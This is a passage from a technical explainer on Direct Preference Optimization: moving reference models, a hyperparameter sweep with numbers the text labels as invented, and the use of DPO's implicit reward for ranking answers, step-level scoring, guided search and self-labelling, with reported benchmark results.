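With w = 0.6, an old reference contributes about 1% after five steps. The reference therefore stays very close to the current policy, so margins remain small and each pair keeps a gradient weight near 0.5. The loss does little to limit total drift, which depends mostly on the learning rate and the number of steps.

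This worked well in several tests, although it sounds dangerous. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested it on a small decision tree. On average over 100 runs, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, while both soft and hard updates reduced the probability of those sequences. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for two versions of Llama 3 8B, with w = 0.8 for the soft update and 32 steps between hard updates.

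| Starting model | DPO | Soft update | Hard update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Base, fine-tuned | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |

The DPO scores come from an earlier paper whose set-up the team copied, so small differences in training could account for part of the gap. The gain of more than 9 points for the fine-tuned base model is harder to explain that way.

Results on smaller models depended heavily on how the reference was updated. For Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries, a hard update every 512 steps won 47% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 42%, with the rest ties. An update every 64 steps won 30% and lost 60%, and a soft update with w = 0.8 won 19% and lost 75%. The same w had worked well for Llama 3, so these settings need tuning too. With w = 0.6, the soft update won on both dialogue and summaries for Pythia 2.8B but lost on both for Pythia 6.9B.

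The team also varied β on Pythia 2.8B and plotted GPT-4's quality ratings against KL from the original model. At low KL, ordinary DPO and the versions with a moving reference performed about equally. At higher KL, ordinary DPO declined while the moving-reference versions kept improving for longer and reached a higher peak, so a large distance from the original model is not harmful in itself. Lowering β in ordinary DPO did not give the same benefit.

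When the reference model is updated during training, the logged margins are measured against its latest copy, so they stay small even when the policy has moved far from the original model. Developers should also keep the original model and measure the policy's KL divergence from it.

### A worked sweep

The numbers in this example are invented. A team trains an 8-billion-parameter model for one epoch with AdamW, using the starting model as the reference. At each of ten checkpoints per run, the team compares the policy's answers with the reference's on 500 held-out prompts. The reference's answers average 200 tokens. Loss and Δ are averages over held-out pairs, and Δ and KL are in nats per answer.

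| Run | β | Learning rate | Final loss | Final Δ | Final KL | Final length | Final win rate | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.56 | 4.5 | 4 | 215 | 58% | 58%, at the end |
| B | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.60 | 3.0 | 2 | 205 | 55% | 55%, at the end |
| C | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.51 | 10 | 11 | 245 | 62% | 63%, at 80% of the epoch |
| D | 0.03 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.65 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 206 | 55% | 55%, at the end |
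| E | 0.03 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.51 | 24 | 38 | 310 | 56% | 64%, at 40% of the epoch |
| F | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.52 | 60 | 120 | 520 | 38% | 62%, at 20% of the epoch |

Run A is stable but conservative. Its average reward margin is 0.3 × 4.5 = 1.35, so a typical pair has a gradient weight of only about 0.2. Longer training would probably improve it slightly.

Runs B and D have almost the same Δ, KL and win rate, although β is more than three times larger in B. The learning rate was too low for β to matter in these runs, so we can't tell from them which value is better. Their losses differ mainly because the loss multiplies Δ by β.

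Run C improves for most of the epoch and loses only 1 point after its peak, which is within the noise. Its answers are 45 tokens longer than the reference's, so the team should check that length does not explain its wins.

Run E ends with the same loss as C, but its KL is more than three times as large and its win rate is 6 points lower. It was about as good as C at 40% of the epoch and then over-optimised.

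Run F is the clearest failure by the end. Its answers have more than doubled in length and are judged worse in most comparisons, even though its loss is within 0.01 of the lowest in the table. Earlier in training, at 20% of the epoch, its checkpoint scored 62%.

The best checkpoints of C, E and F are within 2 points of one another, and differences that small can't be detected with 500 prompts. If their KL values were 10, 12 and 13 nats, then all three runs passed through similarly good policies at a similar distance from the reference, and β mainly determined how far they drifted afterwards. We would conclude that any β below 0.1 is harmful if we looked only at the final checkpoints, or that β makes no difference if we ran only B and D.

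The team should choose C, because stopping C slightly too early or too late does little harm. The team should then repeat C with a second random seed, try β = 0.1 at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶, and test the chosen checkpoint on new prompts.

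## Using the implicit reward to score answers

A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model. Developers can use its implicit reward to pick the best of several answers, find weak steps in a solution or label data for further training. This requires both the trained policy and the exact reference model used in its training. Each model only computes the probability of an existing answer, so neither has to generate anything.

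### Computing a score

The score of an answer y with tokens y₁, y₂, … is

r(x, y) = β Σ_t [log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)],

where y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. To compute it, run both models over the prompt and answer, take the log-probability of each answer token under each model, subtract and add up. Prompt tokens do not count.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and we want to score the answers "It is Canberra" and "It is Sydney" using invented probabilities.

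| Token | Reference | Policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| is | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Canberra (after "It is") | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Sydney (after "It is") | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.92 |

The log-ratios add up to 0.74 for the first answer and −0.73 for the second. The shared opening contributes 0.18 to both, so the comparison depends only on the last word.

Both models must receive exactly the same tokens. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) puts a blank line between reasoning steps for most of the reward models it tests, but not for the implicit one, because an added delimiter would change the probabilities that define the reward.

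Because implicit rewards cannot be compared across prompts, a developer filtering a dataset should rank the answers within each prompt instead of applying one cut-off to the whole dataset.

The effect of answer length should be checked separately, because the sum and the average of the per-token log-ratios can rank answers differently. A 40-token answer with an average log-ratio of 0.05 scores 2 nats, while a 200-token answer with an average of 0.02 scores 4, so the longer answer has the higher sum but the lower average. DPO fits the sum, so the theory supports using it as the score, but Park and colleagues found that it can depend heavily on length when a trained policy wrote the answers. If the sum and the average often pick different winners, human labels for a few hundred pairs can show which is more accurate.

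#### What β changes

Once the model is trained, β does not affect which answer scores highest, because multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change their order. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, omits β from the scoring formula.

β is still needed to turn a score into a predicted preference. The lead of 1.48 nats in the example means that 54% of people should prefer "It is Canberra" if β was 0.1 in training, and 81% if it was 1. It also matters when a developer adds the implicit reward to another reward, since it sets their relative weight.

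Two policies trained with different values of β can rank the same answers differently, because β affects what a policy learns, as it did in Liu and colleagues' sweep.

#### Very unlikely tokens

Log-ratios can be misleading when someone searches the whole vocabulary for the tokens with the highest reward. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log-ratio of 6.9, while one that rises from 20% to 40% has a log-ratio of only 0.69. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) therefore multiplies each log-ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities. The common token then scores 0.21 and the rare one about 0.000003. The weighted score helps show what training changed most, but it is no longer the reward in DPO's derivation.

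### Ranking accuracy compared with explicit reward models

An explicit and an implicit reward model that start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss differ only in how they compute the score.

Early evidence was mixed. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues noted that DPO models did well on the reasoning tasks in RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether reward models rank better answers above worse ones. But other work, including the RewardBench study, found that implicit rewards tended to generalise less well.

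Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit and explicit reward models directly. They trained Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on each of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on the training dataset's held-out pairs and in more than 90% on the other datasets. The gap was usually small, with the implicit model's accuracy 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

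The gap also appeared when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the model writing the answers changed. The second change occurs whenever a developer uses an old reward model to score answers from a newer policy.

#### Changes in wording and changes in subject

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They trained an implicit and an explicit reward model from each of six instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 3B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Llama 3.1 8B. They used three random seeds and trained on either 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs of maths solutions from RewardMATH.

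They then measured accuracy in three situations:

- Familiar data, from the held-out part of the training dataset.
- Changed wording. For the chat models, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish. For the maths models, the test was RewardBench's maths pairs.
- Changed subject, such as maths or code for a model trained on chat.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
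|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Familiar | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Changed subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Familiar | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Changed subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models were better when the wording changed, while implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed. The implicit chat models' 10-point lead on new subjects came from RewardBench's maths pairs (74% against 51%) and code pairs (83% against 75%). On RewardMATH the two types tied at 59%. Razin and colleagues leave explaining the implicit models' advantage to future work.

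Each test set had only 200 pairs, so small differences mean little. The maths results may also be weaker evidence about reasoning than they seem. The explicit maths models were nearly perfect on both maths tests but close to chance on most of the chat tests, so they may have learned some feature that correct solutions share in both maths datasets.

Unlike Lin and colleagues, Razin and colleagues found a large gap on familiar chat data. They suggest that even new answers to similar prompts change the wording. The training may also have contributed. After five epochs on 2,000 pairs, both types ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly, so they could have memorised particular words.

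A smaller experiment isolates the problem. The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agree with a statement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", over answers that disagree, such as "My judgement: never". Both types learned this perfectly. When tested on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly.

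#### Why implicit rewards depend on particular words

To explain this, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step changes the reward of an answer that is not in the data. They simplified the mathematics by assuming that the step does not change the hidden representations, which are the vectors the network computes for each piece of text.

For an explicit model, the change in the unseen answer's reward is proportional to

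h · (h_w − h_l),

where h, h_w and h_l are the representations of the unseen, preferred and rejected answers. If the unseen answer means much the same as the preferred one, its vector is usually similar too, and its reward rises even if the two share no words.

For an implicit model, the change depends on which tokens the answers contain. Suppose each answer is a single token, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 40%, "sure" 30%, "no" 20% and "never" 10%. A step that prefers "yes" to "no" raises the logit of "yes" by a small amount δ and lowers that of "no" by δ. The logits of "sure" and "never" stay the same, but all four probabilities must still add to one. The log-probabilities therefore change by

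- +0.8δ for "yes"
- −1.2δ for "no"
- −0.2δ for both "sure" and "never".

"Sure" becomes less likely even though it means the same as "yes", and the model learns nothing about whether "sure" is better than "never". Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting an implicit reward model's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, however long it trains. An explicit reward model can rank the same tokens correctly if its representations separate them well.

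In longer answers, the effect on an unseen answer is a sum over pairs of tokens. Matching tokens contribute in the expected direction, but different tokens can contribute in the opposite direction if each is likely in the other's place. This is often true of synonyms, which is how accuracy can fall below 50%. The proof covers only fixed representations and one-token training answers, but the predicted pattern still appeared in experiments where the researchers trained all the parameters on ordinary answers.

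#### Verifying without being able to generate

A rival explanation is that an implicit reward model has to learn a harder task. Raising an answer's reward means raising its probability, so the model seems to need to produce good answers as well as recognise them. For many problems, producing a solution is much harder than checking one.

This argument is wrong because it treats relative probability as absolute probability. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer once in a billion tries, and training raises the log-ratio of every correct answer 1 nat above that of every wrong one. The implicit reward now ranks every pair correctly, but the model still gives a correct answer fewer than three times in a billion.

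Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. They trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit model identified the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. The implicit model produced no valid routes when asked to write one for each training and test network.

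The experiment refutes the claim that a model must learn to generate in order to verify. The task is artificial, so the result does not prove that the two abilities never interfere in ordinary text.

Removing the reference model from the implicit reward also did not close the gap, and neither did averaging the explicit model's representations over the whole answer. Changing the learning rate or β made little difference, so stronger regularisation is not an obvious way to close it.

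An explicit reward model is therefore usually the better choice for ranking chat answers. It also separates answers more widely relative to the overall spread of its scores, which gives reinforcement learning a clearer signal. The implicit reward is most attractive when a DPO model already exists and training another model would cost too much.

### Step-level rewards from outcome labels

A maths solution may contain dozens of steps, while an automatic checker tests only the final answer. A process reward model scores each step, but training one usually requires people to label the steps. The log-ratio can score steps without those labels because it is a sum over tokens, which can be split by step.

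*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a reward model on whole solutions marked correct or incorrect. If s is β times a solution's log-ratio, the loss is −log σ(s) for a correct solution and −log(1 − σ(s)) for an incorrect one. After training, a step's score is the part of s that comes from its tokens. The method beat existing process reward models on the MATH benchmark with much less compute, and adding labels for individual steps did not improve it further. Collecting more solutions per problem helped more than collecting more problems.

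PRIME uses the same idea during reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME keeps updating a separate implicit reward model on the correctness of the policy's new answers. It then trains the policy on both the step rewards and the final outcome.

Unlike DPO's loss, this loss treats each solution separately, so Z does not cancel. If 95% of the reference model's solutions to an easy problem are correct, no model can raise the probability of every one of them by more than about 5%, which is a log-ratio of 0.05. The scores of correct solutions to easy problems must therefore stay close to zero.

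#### When step scores are wrong

As with DPO's token rewards, a label for the whole solution determines only the total score, not each step's share. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the step scores can therefore reflect formatting or other incidental features instead of sound reasoning.

Their remedy is to train on every partial solution. After t tokens, the model computes the average log-ratio so far,

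v(t) = (β/t) Σ_{i≤t} log [π(y_i | x, y_<i)/π_ref(y_i | x, y_<i)],

and learns to predict from it whether the solution will end in a correct answer. A partial solution with no mistakes can still end badly, so the labels are noisy, but over many samples they show how promising each beginning is.

The table gives F₁ scores on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find mistaken steps. An F₁ score combines two kinds of accuracy into one number out of 100.

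| Reward model | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit (Q-RM) | 38.2 | 45.3 | 27.3 | 37.7 |
| Implicit, DPO | 27.8 | 42.4 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| Implicit, outcome labels | 25.4 | 42.2 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
| Implicit, every partial solution | 39.1 | 45.6 | 34.0 | 38.3 |

After training on partial solutions, the implicit reward model no longer scored below the explicit one. The log-ratio can therefore give useful step scores, and much of the weakness comes from the training loss. ProcessBench solutions also have a different format from the training data, so the low scores of the two older methods are consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding about surface wording.

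Gao and colleagues then used the rewards in reinforcement learning. The next table shows the average percentage of problems solved across five maths benchmarks. The two GRPO rows with step rewards also use the outcome reward.

| Training | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
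| GRPO with DPO step rewards | 14.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| GRPO with partial-solution rewards | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |

PRIME improved on outcome-only training for both Qwen models but neither Llama model, and DPO's step rewards helped two of the four. These differences are at most 1 point. Training on partial solutions helped all four models, by 0.1 to 2.8 points. Someone with a reliable outcome checker should therefore start with the outcome reward alone and add step rewards only if they improve on it.

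Token scores can also depend on when training stops. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked which tokens had the largest implicit rewards during a DPO run. The overall ranking of tokens gradually approached its final order, but the top 20% at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the final top 20%. Anyone who uses token scores to explain a model's judgement should check that neighbouring checkpoints give similar scores.

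PRIME requires outcomes that are either right or wrong. For agents that act over many steps, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) instead applies a DPO-style loss to pairs of attempts at the same task, with the previous policy as the reference, which requires only a judgement of which attempt went better.

### Search guided by log-ratios

The simplest search is best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. How much a larger N helps depends on how well the scorer picks among more answers. When Gao and colleagues used DPO's implicit reward to choose among a Qwen3 0.6B model's solutions to MATH problems, accuracy was 41.6% with 4 candidates and 42.2% with 64. With the version trained on partial solutions, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 47.6%. For Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy with DPO's reward did rise with more candidates, from 29.2% to 34.6%.

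Beam search on a DPO policy has a similar limit. When Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested it, too many beams made the summaries worse. They suggest it may be safer to have one model propose answers and a DPO-trained model rank them, because the search then covers only answers the first model is likely to write.

A small model's log-ratios can also steer a larger model. In proxy tuning, the probability of each next token is proportional to

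π_large × (π_small, tuned / π_small, untuned)^β,

where β is now the strength of the steering, so raising it moves the large model further from its original behaviour. Suppose the large model gives two tokens 60% and 40%, and tuning changed the small model's probabilities from 50% each to 20% and 80%. At β = 1 the large model's probabilities become 27% and 73%. This applies the small model's preference training to the large model without training the large one.

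Contrastive decoding uses the log-ratio of a single model and its reference. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) gives each possible next token the score

(1 − α) log(π/π_ref) + α log π,

where α, between 0 and 1, is a mixing weight and not the KL coefficient of offline reinforcement learning. At α = 1 this is ordinary decoding, and smaller values favour tokens with a high implicit reward. The method first discards every token that is much less likely under π than the top choice, since a nearly impossible token can have a very large log-ratio.

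As α fell from 1, the implicit reward of the answers kept rising. An explicit reward model's scores also rose until α reached about 0.5, but improved little below that. Maximising the implicit reward was therefore unnecessary, and training on the answers worked best with α between 0.3 and 0.5.

### Training a policy on its own implicit reward

Suppose a DPO model scores its own answers with its implicit reward and then trains on the results. If that reward is frozen and β and the reference policy stay the same, training leaves the model unchanged because it is already the optimal policy for that reward.

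Using the trained policy as the reference for a second exact round has the same effect as halving β, as with other moving references. In the example with answers A, B and C at β = 1, the second round raises the probability of A from 78% to 92%. It also strengthens anything else the first round learned, including a bias towards long answers.

Recomputing the reward from the current policy at every step gives a worse result. The average reward then equals β KL(π ‖ π_ref) for any policy, so a KL penalty with the same β cancels it exactly. With a weaker penalty, the objective rewards the policy for moving away from the reference, whether or not its answers improve. PRIME avoids this by keeping its reward model separate from the policy and correcting it with new outcome labels.

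#### Self-labelling for further rounds of DPO

DICE (2024) uses the implicit reward to choose preferred and rejected answers from a DPO model's own samples, then trains on those pairs with DPO. It always labels the higher-scoring answer as preferred, so the ideal margin is infinite at any β. If it instead drew each label at random using the model's own predicted probability, and kept the original reference, the current policy would already minimise the loss.

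Lin and colleagues compared self-labelling with labelling by an explicit reward model. They trained Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback and then ran two more rounds of DPO on new prompts. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Labels for the extra rounds | After first DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Explicit reward model | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |

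Self-labelling added 1 point and labelling with the explicit reward model added almost 4, although both reward models learned from the same original preferences. This result comes from one small model, but it matches the ranking tests. Implicit rewards handle new prompts and new answers less well than explicit ones.

#### A larger gain from contrastive decoding

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports more success with a related method. The method uses a model's versions from before and after DPO to generate answers by contrastive decoding, then fine-tunes the original model on those answers. A further DPO stage uses the same answers as the preferred responses and ordinary samples from the fine-tuned model as the rejected ones.

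| Method | Qwen2.5 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5 3B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3.2 3B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 29.4% | 31.4% | 44.3% | 29.3% |
| SimPO | 34.1% | 34.0% | 50.1% | 31.2% |
| Contrastive, both stages | 35.9% | 34.7% | 53.5% | 32.6% |

The method beat DPO by 3 to 9 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval, so a model's own implicit reward can be worth training on. But SimPO achieved most of this gain without a second round. The theory implies that the method should also be compared with plain DPO at a smaller β, but the experiment does not show whether that would have done as well.

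The method is more clearly useful for passing preferences from a small model to a larger one. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary answers from the DPO-trained 3B model raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate only from 32.3% to 33.0%. Fine-tuning it on contrastive answers from the same small model raised the rate to 38.7%, and the DPO stage raised it further to 43.0%. Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern, starting at 28.1% and reaching 28.7% after ordinary answers, 33.7% after contrastive ones and 38.3% after DPO. The implicit reward adds something the larger model lacked, because it comes from preference training that only the small model received.
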